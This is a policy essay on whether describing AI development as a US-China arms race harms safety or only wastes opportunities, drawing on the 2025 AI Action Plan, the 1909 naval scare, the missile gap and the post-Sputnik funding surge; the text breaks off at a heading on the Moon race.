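# Does Calling AI an Arms Race Do Real Harm, or Only Waste an Opportunity?

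## What the dispute is about

Arms-race framing means describing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between rival states, usually the United States and China, that one side must win. Politicians, company executives and commentators have talked this way for about a decade, and critics have objected for nearly as long, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Some think the framing wastes an opportunity because it drives away talent and cuts off collaboration. In their view, AI arrives later and works less well than it might have, but no catastrophe follows. Others think the framing changes what governments do, and so makes accidents, war or a loss of human control over AI more likely. Defenders of the framing answer that the rivalry is real and that naming it prompts useful action.

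On 23 July 2025, the White House published a prominent example, a 23-page policy blueprint titled "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces the opening with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The plan begins by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, whichever side has the biggest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It says America and its allies must win this race, as America won the space race.

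Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, treat those sentences as the premise of the administration's turn against regulation. The two law professors argue that a government that thinks it is in a race rewards speed over caution and may frighten a rival into striking first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also start from the administration's language and name the dangers of being overtaken by a rival, war, and losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This is the real-harm view, that the framing changes policy in ways that make accidents, war or loss of control more likely.

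Other critics find the same lines unhelpful for milder reasons. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* calls the plan's idea of a race zero-sum and a poor fit for a technology that needs collaboration across sectors and cultures. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wants America to keep its lead and objects only to the wording. The government publicly calls for "dominance" while hoping that allies will build on American technology, and foreign governments already worry about how much they depend on American cloud providers. These complaints fit the missed-opportunity view that the framing reduces progress, quality and cooperation but does not cause catastrophe.

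Some readers thought the opening was correct. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* warned that America could still lose as Chinese capabilities advanced, and that the contest would decide whose policies and values shape global norms. Outside observers generally told The Hill that the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

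### The vocabulary

An arms race is a build-up of weapons in which each of two or more rivals arms mainly in response to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. In a technology race, countries compete to develop or adopt a technology that will make them richer and stronger, whether or not it is a weapon, as European states did with steam power and factories. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) classes AI competition as a technology race because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a tank. Technology races can still have brutal results. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia, which was slow to industrialise, raised its own by only 7%. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

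Framing means describing a matter so that some of its features stand out and others fade. A rise in Chinese research spending, for instance, can be presented as science news or as a new "Sputnik moment". Arms-race framing in this broad sense includes talk that never mentions weapons. The Action Plan invokes the Moon landing, but it still counts as arms-race framing because it describes a contest between states that one side must win.

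Critics of the framing also draw on the ideas of the security dilemma and the self-fulfilling prophecy. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. For example, Washington might build data centres so that Beijing cannot surprise it, and Beijing might see preparations for cyberattack and build its own. Each would then have what looks like evidence of the threat it feared. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that becomes true because people act on it, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their savings and cause it to fail. Arbel and Tokson combine the two ideas, arguing that politicians who announce a race set off investment that the other country reads as hostile, and that its response then seems to prove them right. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett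 School at Cambridge, the editors likewise attribute the framing's power less to its accuracy than to its capacity to come true.

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its safety standards for fear that others will gain by lowering theirs. For example, two companies may both prefer to test for six months, but each settles for three because the other might. This can happen between two firms in the same city and doesn't require hostile states.

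### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI and China shift between three questions: whether there is a race, whether racing is wise, and what effect calling it a race has. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

Whether there is a race depends a good deal on what would count as the finish. Arbel and Tokson see a continuing competition with no finish line, in which discoveries leak quickly to whoever is behind. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races, including one to innovate and another to integrate AI into the economy. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips (the rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them), which is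 odd for a government determined to win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), goes further, saying that the race in practice is mainly between American companies. Hardly any of these writers deny that the United States and China compete. Turobov (2026) wants policymakers to drop the arms race image, but says in *Beyond the AI arms race* that dismissing the competition would be naive.

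Even if the race is real, running it may be unwise, and the two sides of that debate don't need to discuss rhetoric. The best-known argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan makes two big assumptions, that China would refrain from a preventive war and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety.

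Calling AI an arms race can have as much effect when the description is false as when it is true. The CNAS essay denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that perceptions of one could lead states to cut corners on testing and field unsafe weapons. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, similarly claims that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", reduces the likelihood of safety precautions. But if the narrative and the reality have the same effect, observing that effect does not show which of them produced it.

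### From words to outcomes

For calling AI an arms race to do real harm, the words have to change beliefs, the beliefs have to change policy, and the policy has to change outcomes. Suppose officials hear for years that China will seize any lead America gives up, and come to believe it. They drop a rule that made companies test new models before release. A company then releases a model with a fault, and people die. The words caused those deaths only if they changed the officials' minds, the rule would otherwise have survived, and the tests would have caught the fault.

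The missed-opportunity view depends on much the same causal chain, but with a milder outcome. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, Toner, an AI policy researcher, predicted that a government that tried to keep AI within its borders would mostly drive its best researchers abroad. Her prediction is about restrictions, so using it to criticize race talk requires showing that such talk leads to them.

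Evidence that describing AI as a competition changes people's beliefs is mostly indirect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for such descriptions and sorted them by purpose. Most writers used the description to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to motivate a change or criticised the description itself. In the United States, those using it to motivate change came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. As a proportion of all AI articles in three outlets, the framing peaked in 2015. These counts show who used the description and why, but not whether it changed readers' minds.

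There is testimony about how beliefs become policy. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, said of Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The remark is good evidence that the word is persuasive. It also suggests that the people who use it have often already chosen their policy.

People have used the same framing to support opposite policies. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The AI company Anthropic, in its response to the Action Plan, agreed that chips are a matter of "geostrategic competition" and concluded that America should sell fewer of them to China and require AI developers to disclose more about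 safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, noted that the plan opens in "Full Racing Mindset" but judged most of its substance sound. Belief in the race therefore determines little about policy by itself, though it may make some proposals easy to defend and others, such as a joint slowdown with China, hard to mention.

The last step is the hardest to check, because the catastrophes in question have not happened. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race raises the risk by leaving less time for work on alignment, pulling money and people away from safety research, and encouraging secrecy. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that if Beijing took talk of Western AI domination seriously, it might act pre-emptively, so American rhetoric could raise the danger even if American rules stayed the same.

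The main rival explanation is that something else produces both the race talk and the policy. CSET calls rhetoric a "barometer" of opinion, which should worry critics of race talk, because a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. One possible cause is the rivalry itself. Two large powers that distrust each other would probably compete over chips and military software whatever their leaders called it. Reporters quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recall that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China, whatever those officials said in public. This suggests that the officials sincerely believed in the rivalry, but it doesn't show where that belief came from.

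Commercial interest is the other possible explanation for the policy. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports that the "beat China" message came largely from inside an industry with direct access to the White House. Transformer accepts that some promoters of the race story are sincere, but says others want government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) observes that the plan's emphasis on speed suited companies that were already lobbying against regulation. If lobbying explains the policy, dropping the word "race" might change the speeches but not the policy. The plan also argued for deregulation on grounds other than China, quoting Vice President Vance's warning that onerous rules would favour incumbents and paralyse a promising technology.

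These explanations can each be partly true. A company may want a rule gone for the sake of its profits and still need the China argument to win the last few votes. Arbel and Tokson allow for this when they write that a race policy can give laboratories "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Telling the explanations apart requires evidence about whether the policy was already under consideration before the talk of a race began, and whether governments that heard less of that talk did the same thing.

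### Compared with what?

The arms-race framing does harm if it leaves the world worse off than it would have been without it. People in this dispute imagine different versions of that alternative world, or counterfactual, often without saying so. Some imagine the same rivalry with milder language. Others imagine the American and Chinese governments cooperating, which makes the framing look far more harmful because people then blame it for the whole rivalry. Defenders tend to imagine a world in which America failed to mobilize and what the R Street Institute calls China's "tech authoritarianism" became dominant, so to them the framing can seem to have prevented something worse.

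Arbel and Tokson are unusually explicit about what would happen without a policy built on the idea of a race. They write that ordinary competition would continue and development would not stall, but laboratories would balance safety and speed more carefully. This is a plausible guess, supported by argument rather than measurement. Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation makes it less certain, because companies that are mainly racing one another might hurry just as much if nobody mentioned China.

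Whether the race framing does harm or only wastes an opportunity also depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose two governments would have set up a joint scheme for testing AI systems, but talk of a race leads them to drop the idea, and a fault that the scheme would have caught then causes a disaster. Compared with the situation before their talks, when there was no scheme, the framing only wasted an opportunity, but compared with what would have happened otherwise, it caused the disaster. Turobov describes the effect of the race image as a missed opportunity to help build international arrangements for governing AI. He also believes those arrangements could manage AI's risks, and if he is right about that, missing the opportunity could be dangerous.

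Even with an agreed counterfactual, a likely small loss and an unlikely large one are awkward to compare. A calculation helps, and every number in it is invented. Suppose that race talk is certain to cost 3% of one year's benefits from AI, through lost talent and collaboration. Suppose, as an alternative, that it costs no progress but raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2.0% to 2.1%. Write *B* for a year's benefits and *C* for the cost of the catastrophe. The expected cost, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, is 0.03 × *B* in the one case and an extra 0.001 × *C* in the other. The added risk is worse only if

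0.001 × *C* > 0.03 × *B*, that is, if *C* > 30 × *B*.

The expected cost of a catastrophe outweighs the lost progress only if the catastrophe would cost more than 30 times a year's benefits. If those benefits are worth $1 trillion, the lost progress comes to $30 billion. A $10 trillion catastrophe would add an expected cost of $10 billion, and a $100 trillion catastrophe would add $100 billion.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the 3% loss recurs every year for ten years, with the benefits held steady and no discount for the future, the catastrophe must cost 300 times a year's benefits before it outweighs the lost progress. Doubt about causes also raises the threshold. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the words cause the added risk, rather than the underlying rivalry or the lobbying, the expected rise due to the words is 0.01 percentage points, and the threshold for a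 single year's loss is again 300.

Human extinction, which Rendall and colleagues consider a possible result of misaligned superintelligence, would pass either threshold on almost any valuation. But when *C* is that large, even a tiny rise in probability is enough to decide the comparison, so the main question is whether there is good reason to believe the probability rises at all. Defenders of the framing would also count the harms it might prevent. If race talk lowered the chance of an equally bad outcome, such as permanent domination by an authoritarian state, by 0.2 percentage points while raising the chance of an accident by 0.1, it would make the world safer on balance.

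## Britain's naval scare and America's missile gap, 1909 to 1962

Britain in 1909 and the United States in the late 1950s both overestimated a rival's build-up and ordered more weapons. The archives are now open, so historians can compare what each government believed about its rival with what the rival had, and then see what the government did because of the mistake. They cannot yet do this for AI. If race talk can do serious harm, these two cases are good places to look for it.

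### The naval scare of 1909

Before the First World War, Britain judged its safety by how many battleships it had. Under the "two-power standard", the Royal Navy was supposed to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two naval powers combined. HMS Dreadnought entered service in 1906 and made older battleships nearly obsolete, so the count that mattered was of ships like it, known as dreadnoughts.

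Germany normally built to a published timetable, and the British expected it to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Late in 1908, reports reached London that German shipyards were already collecting materials for ships they were not due to start until April 1909. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, raised its forecast to 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain expected to have 18. Germany actually had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

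The forecast soon became public, and the Conservative opposition took it up. The party's leader, Arthur Balfour, calculated that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's ten by December 1910 (The Spectator, 1909). By the end of the month he was predicting 25 German ships by March 1912, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a critical history by campaigners against the arms trade. The Conservative MP George Wyndham's slogan, "We want eight and we won't wait", spread to the music halls. The journalist Robert Blatchford told readers that Germany was preparing to invade. H. H. Mulliner, whose Coventry Ordnance Works had an idle gun factory, had been warning the government about German armaments since 1906, and on 3 March 1909 he put his case to the prime minister in person.

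Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. The Admiralty wanted six for 1909, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who led the cabinet members trying to limit spending, offered four. The cabinet agreed to order four at once and four more if the German threat proved real. On 26 July the First Lord of the Admiralty, Reginald McKenna, confirmed the second four, and the Commons approved them by 290 votes to 98.

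Lloyd George dismissed the intelligence as "contractors' gossip", and many historians have agreed. Seligmann's archival research shows that it was more reliable than that. From October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin, Captain Herbert Heath, reported that shipyards had received contracts about six months early. The Admiralty distrusted Mulliner because he stood to profit, so it relied for confirmation on Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who by then worked for Vickers, another arms firm. When the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to admit him, Dawson walked out on the ice in front of it and saw work under way on the keel of a large battleship. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted that he had promised two contracts early and said he had done so to get a better price.

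British officials wrongly assumed that ships begun early would also be finished early. They thought Germany could complete a dreadnought in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months, partly because armour plate arrived late, and neither of the two ships entered service ahead of time. In August 1908 Admiral Fisher, the Admiralty's professional head, had also passed on a harmless explanation, a report that Germany might start an extra ship because its dockyards were short of work. He came to prefer a more sinister explanation, and told one of the king's secretaries that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

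Without the scare, Britain would still have ordered dreadnoughts in 1909. Lloyd George and Churchill planned to order four that year and decide on two more the next. The alarm therefore accounts for between two and four ships, and perhaps fewer, because some of the case for them was true. Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* (1909) records McKenna telling the Commons in July that over three years Britain had laid down eight large armoured ships and Germany eleven, and that Italy and Austria had each announced four. He warned that Britain would lose its superiority if it kept building at the same rate, but did not claim that there was "the faintest ground for alarm" that year.

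The hostility also began before the scare. Troeller writes in *Pre-War Era 1910-1914* that crises over Morocco in 1905 and Bosnia in 1908 had already convinced many British officials that Germany meant to dominate Europe. News of faster German shipbuilding strengthened that belief and led the public to share it.

Arming All Sides argues that the scare created mutual suspicion and so helped push Europe towards war. The best evidence is from 1912, when Churchill, by then First Lord, proposed that Britain and Germany stop building warships for a year. Tirpitz dismissed the idea as "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare". The scare had therefore damaged Britain's credibility somewhat, though Tirpitz had spent his career enlarging the fleet and needed little excuse to refuse a pause. The war began in 1914 with a quarrel between Austria and Serbia, after Germany had shifted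 money from its navy to its army. By then Churchill was glad of the extra ships he had opposed. A defender of the scare can say that Britain was better prepared for 1914 because it had overestimated the danger of 1912.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At a Soviet air show in 1955, Western military attachés saw more long-range jet bombers than they had thought existed. The historian Tim Naftali said at a forum transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the pilots tricked the attachés by flying in a long loop, out of sight and back, so that they counted the same aircraft several times. The journalist Fred Kaplan told the forum that American analysts used the air show and the floor area of Soviet factories to forecast 500 bombers by 1961. Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then worked out that the factories could not be producing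 nearly that many. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

By then the forecast had affected spending. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, and the American bomber fleet eventually passed 2,500 aircraft. Many of those were B-47s, which the Air Force had begun buying well before the air show, so the "bomber gap" explains only part of the fleet.

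Fear of Soviet missiles soon replaced fear of Soviet bombers. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. A commission appointed by Eisenhower warned that a year of maximum danger was coming, when a surprise missile attack might destroy most American bombers on the ground. Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, while Air Force intelligence expected 500.

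Agency historians later compared the forecasts of February 1960 with the actual numbers. The figures in the table count Soviet ICBM launchers and come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast of the intelligence agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
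| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The Air Force's forecasts were the least accurate, but only for the later years. For mid-1961, when the danger was supposed to be greatest, every agency was wrong by a factor of at least 35. The CIA had no case officers in the Soviet Union, according to Gene Poteat, a retired agency scientist at the forum. Analysts therefore based the low end of the forecast on what one missile factory could produce and the high end on what two could. In August 1959, a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had carried out only 25 test flights instead of the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that Moscow was not in a hurry. It still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be ready by late 1962. Nobody in Washington knew that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their first, very cumbersome ICBM and wait for a better one.

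Lowering the forecast was politically awkward. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told a congressional committee that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat who hoped to become president, chaired a hearing to find out why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Allen Dulles, the CIA director, faced hours of hostile questions. Parkinson and Potter write that the senators' scepticism influenced the next several estimates.

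Several groups gained from the larger numbers. The Air Force wanted bombers and missiles, and a big Soviet force was the best argument for them. Democrats wanted to show that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind, and John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again when he ran for president. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office. Thielmann finds it hard to reach firm conclusions about why the Air Force and the Democrats preferred the high figures, though both plainly benefited.

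The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the alarmists their most useful evidence. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" and in February 1959 announced mass production of ICBMs, which CIA analysts accepted as fact. When his son asked at the time why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The historian John Prados told the forum that a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs could see the American estimates, so Khrushchev knew what the Americans believed when he bluffed. A president who called the bluff without proof would have taken a serious risk, particularly while Khrushchev was threatening West Berlin.

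### What the satellites showed, and what America built

The first evidence against a missile gap came in April 1960, when, according to a Defense Department history, a working group of officers and analysts could find only one operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union, the test range at Tyuratam. By September 1961, photographs from the new Corona satellites had given analysts good coverage of more than half the areas where they thought ICBMs most likely. They had identified just three launch complexes under construction and two other possible sites. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), they cut their estimate of operational Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

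Air Force intelligence insisted on an estimate of about 50. One of its four stated reasons was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Its officers were treating hostile behaviour as evidence of weapons they could not find. Kaplan described a similar reluctance within the CIA to accept a low count. Everyone there assumed that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. A few dozen missiles could not do that, so accepting a low count meant admitting that analysts had misjudged Soviet aims as well as missile production.

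The United States was ahead throughout the supposed missile gap. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, before the first Soviet one, and Thielmann writes that the Soviets never had more ICBMs deployed during that period. Kennedy nevertheless expanded the missile programmes he had inherited. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, his adviser Carl Kaysen argued in 1961 that the planned force was based on an exaggerated estimate and might provoke a Soviet build-up. Officials still set the number of ICBMs at 1,200 that November. The country stopped in 1967 with 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

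Some of that force would have existed without the scare. Eisenhower had already ordered the two main systems, the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine, and any president would have wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack. The scare's effect is easier to see in the number of missiles. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that 950 Minutemen were the fewest he could propose to Congress without being fiercely attacked, when the generals wanted 3,000. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that America would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. In an earlier conversation, which Kennedy secretly recorded, he said more bluntly that people in the Pentagon had created a "myth" that "did great harm to the nation". Kennedy laughed and admitted that he had helped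 to spread it.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected to building a general rule on this episode. In his count, American analysts overestimated Soviet deployments for about three years and then underestimated them for far longer. He added that American spending on strategic forces had fallen almost continuously since its peak between 1956 and 1961, which is hard to reconcile with an arms race driven by its own exaggerations. His objection is fair against the claim that governments always inflate threats. It does less to excuse the missile gap, because the forecasts were most inflated in the years when spending peaked.

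### Did the missile gap lead to the Cuban crisis?

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Some historians trace that crisis to the false missile gap. On their account, fear of a Soviet lead drove the United States to build a lead of its own. Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced it in a speech in October 1961, saying that even after a Soviet surprise attack America could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets had struck. This ended Khrushchev's bluff. He could not quickly build more ICBMs, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and the following spring he decided to send some to Cuba, 90 miles from Florida.

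The numbers fit this explanation well. In September 1961 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of up to 1,100 nautical miles, most of them facing Europe, and expected a 2,000-nautical-mile missile to be ready soon. Khrushchev chose the 1,100- and 2,000-nautical-mile missiles for Cuba. He planned to put 40 launchers there, and in mid-1962 he had 38 ICBM launchers at home, so the move would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to reach the United States.

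But much of the American lead did not come from the scare. The United States had far more bombers, and it had begun its first ICBM, the Atlas, years before Sputnik. Most of the missiles Kennedy added were still on order in the spring of 1962. With accurate intelligence from 1957 onwards, the United States would probably have had a smaller lead by then, but still a large one. Khrushchev might also have minded the lead less if he hadn't spent four years claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead. If so, his boasts contributed to the crisis as much as American alarm did.

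Khrushchev gave a different reason in his memoirs, where he wrote that he wanted above all to protect Cuba. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and the CIA was still running a sabotage campaign against Fidel Castro's government. In *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow doubt that this was the main motive, because Soviet troops and short-range weapons could have deterred an invasion more cheaply and with less risk. They give more weight to the missile balance and to Khrushchev's wish to force the West out of Berlin.

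American missiles in Turkey also angered Khrushchev. The United States had offered such missiles to its allies in December 1957, largely to reassure them after Sputnik. This links the scare to the Cuban crisis in a second and more direct way, because the United States placed weapons near the Soviet border partly out of fear that it was behind. The missile gap was probably one contributing cause of the crisis, but nobody has shown that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba without it.

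### Why groups exaggerate threats

The political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general explanation for this kind of error in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He looked to domestic politics to explain why great powers so often take on more territory, weapons and enemies than they can sustain.

Snyder begins with an imbalance of interests. A navy, an arms maker or a colonial trading company gains a great deal from an aggressive policy, while each taxpayer loses a little, so those who gain organise better. They also tend to know more than anyone else about the threat. An air force, for example, has the best information on enemy bombers, and outsiders struggle to check its claims. Such groups then trade favours. In imperial Germany, industrialists got a battle fleet and landowners got tariffs on imported grain. The combined policy antagonised Britain and Russia at once, though neither group had set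 out to antagonise both.

To win public support for the package, the coalition needs arguments that make it sound necessary for national security. Snyder calls these myths. Typical ones are that conquest benefits the conqueror, that the side that strikes first wins, and that a rival is terribly dangerous but will back down if treated firmly. In the last step, which he calls blowback, politicians repeat the myths until they believe them, or until voters believe them and will punish anyone who changes course.

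Snyder's theory fits the Air Force and the Democrats of 1960 quite well. It also helps explain why officials corrected the error within about four years. Snyder expects the worst exaggeration in countries where a few narrow interest groups divide power among themselves, as in Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1930s. In a democracy, other groups have reasons to check the claims. The CIA did not stand to gain new bombers, and its economists disproved the bomber gap.

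Britain in 1909 is a harder case for Snyder's theory. Mulliner looks like one of Snyder's lobbyists, but the Admiralty discounted his claims. McKenna had taken office as an opponent of naval spending and risked his career by changing his mind. Seligmann concludes that McKenna and the admirals sincerely believed their forecast. Snyder's theory allows for sincere believers, since blowback produces them, but because it covers both cynics and converts, it is difficult to refute with evidence about motives. It is more useful for identifying whose numbers need an independent check. Rendall and colleagues apply it this way to AI, comparing the technology industry's warnings about China to earlier claims by groups with inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

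### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have used larger samples to estimate how often a build-up ends in war, which two cases cannot show. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He scored each pair of states by how fast both had been raising military spending before the dispute and classed the high scores as arms races. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race (82%) and in three of the other 71 (4%).

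A gap that wide drew immediate criticism, much of it about the two world wars. Wallace counted disputes by pairs of states, so a war with three great powers on each side could enter the data as nine separate wars. Most of his 26 wars were fragments of 1914–1918 or 1939–1945, so they were not independent evidence. Paul Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, added that Wallace had multiplied the two states' growth rates. One country arming very fast could therefore produce a high score even if the other was hardly responding, which is not an arms race in the usual sense.

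Diehl merged the overlapping disputes, which left 86, and counted a build-up as mutual only if both states had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. Twelve of the disputes followed a mutual build-up, and three of those (25%) became wars. Of the other 74, ten (14%) became wars. The difference is small and rests on very few cases. If one of the three wars had been avoided, the first figure would have been 17%. Diehl also pointed out that ten of the 13 wars broke out without a preceding mutual build-up.

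Later research partly supported Wallace. Susan Sample (1997) compared the two methods in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* and found that disputes during mutual build-ups were more likely to become wars on either measure of a build-up. In later work she found that the link held before the Second World War and largely disappeared after it, perhaps because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. Wallace and Diehl had looked only at states already in a dispute, so they missed arms races that never led to one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) instead identified arms races between long-standing rivals first and then checked what followed. They found that racing rivals had more disputes and more wars than rivals who were not racing.

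On balance, arms races between great powers were associated with a higher risk of war, at least before 1945. This correlation does not prove that the weapons caused the wars. States that expect to fight each other buy weapons, so hostility could produce both the build-up and the war. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some rivalries are more bitter than others.

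These researchers measured military spending, not rhetoric, so their results cannot show whether alarming talk starts an arms race or merely accompanies one. Evidence for that has to come from cases like those of 1909 and 1960, where officials left records of what they believed and what they would have ordered otherwise. Those records support the claim that alarming talk can change how many weapons a government buys. The difference was a few ships in Britain and may have been hundreds of missiles in the United States.

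Exaggerated claims had this effect only where people already had reason to be afraid. Germany was building a large fleet, and the Soviet Union had tested the first ICBM and threatened Berlin. A false report about French battleships would probably have caused little stir in London in 1909, since France was by then a friend. Existing hostility made the inflated numbers believable, secrecy made them hard to disprove, and politicians and lobbyists made them hard to ignore. The evidence that the extra weapons led to war is much weaker. It is thin for 1914, and for Cuba the connection is plausible but disputed, and that crisis ended without a war. These cases therefore support the real-harm view's claim that exaggerating a race can change policy, but they do not establish that the change brings catastrophe.

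## Sputnik, the Moon and Japan's computer project, 1957 to 1993

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the fear behind the missile gap also led Congress to pay for laboratories, scholarships and a new space agency. About 25 years later, American and British computer scientists used fear of Japan to win money for AI. Both episodes are hard to explain on the missed-opportunity view, because American space flight and computing did very well in several respects when that view implies they should have suffered.

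### What followed Sputnik

Within a year of the launch, the United States had two new research agencies and a new education law. The Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) in February 1958, and President Eisenhower signed the act creating NASA in July. Congress gave the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, $134 million for 1959, almost $100 million more than the year before, according to Military Wiki. In September 1958, Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act. It offered loans and fellowships to students and gave states money to improve the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages, according to Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958*. The law was the first major federal effort to shape school curricula since 1917.

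Much of this was in preparation before Sputnik. The United States had announced in 1955 that it would launch a scientific satellite, and *American Spacecraft* describes space science and military uses of space as established fields before the act that created NASA. NASA absorbed an aeronautics agency founded in 1915. Americans had been discussing school reform for most of a decade, according to Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007), and a group of physicists had begun rewriting the high-school physics course in 1956.

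Before Sputnik, opponents of federal aid to schools had defeated one bill after another. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested after the launch that an education bill be promoted as a defence measure, and its sponsors put the word "Defense" in the title. Senator Lyndon Johnson saw an issue that could help his career and his party. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* reports that he began planning a public inquiry into American missiles and satellites on the night of the launch. Alarm over Sputnik won votes for plans that other people already had, and without it Congress might have passed a smaller education law some years later.

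A Senate history reproduced by Time.Graphics partly credits the act's loans for the growth in college enrolment from 3.6 million students in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. But enrolment would have risen steeply anyway, because the large generation born after 1945 reached college age in those years.

ARPA's effect on AI is easier to trace. The field began without ARPA's money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where researchers drew up an agenda for AI, and the Air Force and Navy paid for early work by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) credits that office with turning AI from a collection of small projects into a large field. Newell later wrote that such support "had not been in our wildest imaginings". For the first ten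 to fifteen years, researchers could mostly choose their own problems. The Sputnik scare had led to generous, long-term funding, nearly the opposite of what the missed-opportunity view predicts.

### The race to the Moon

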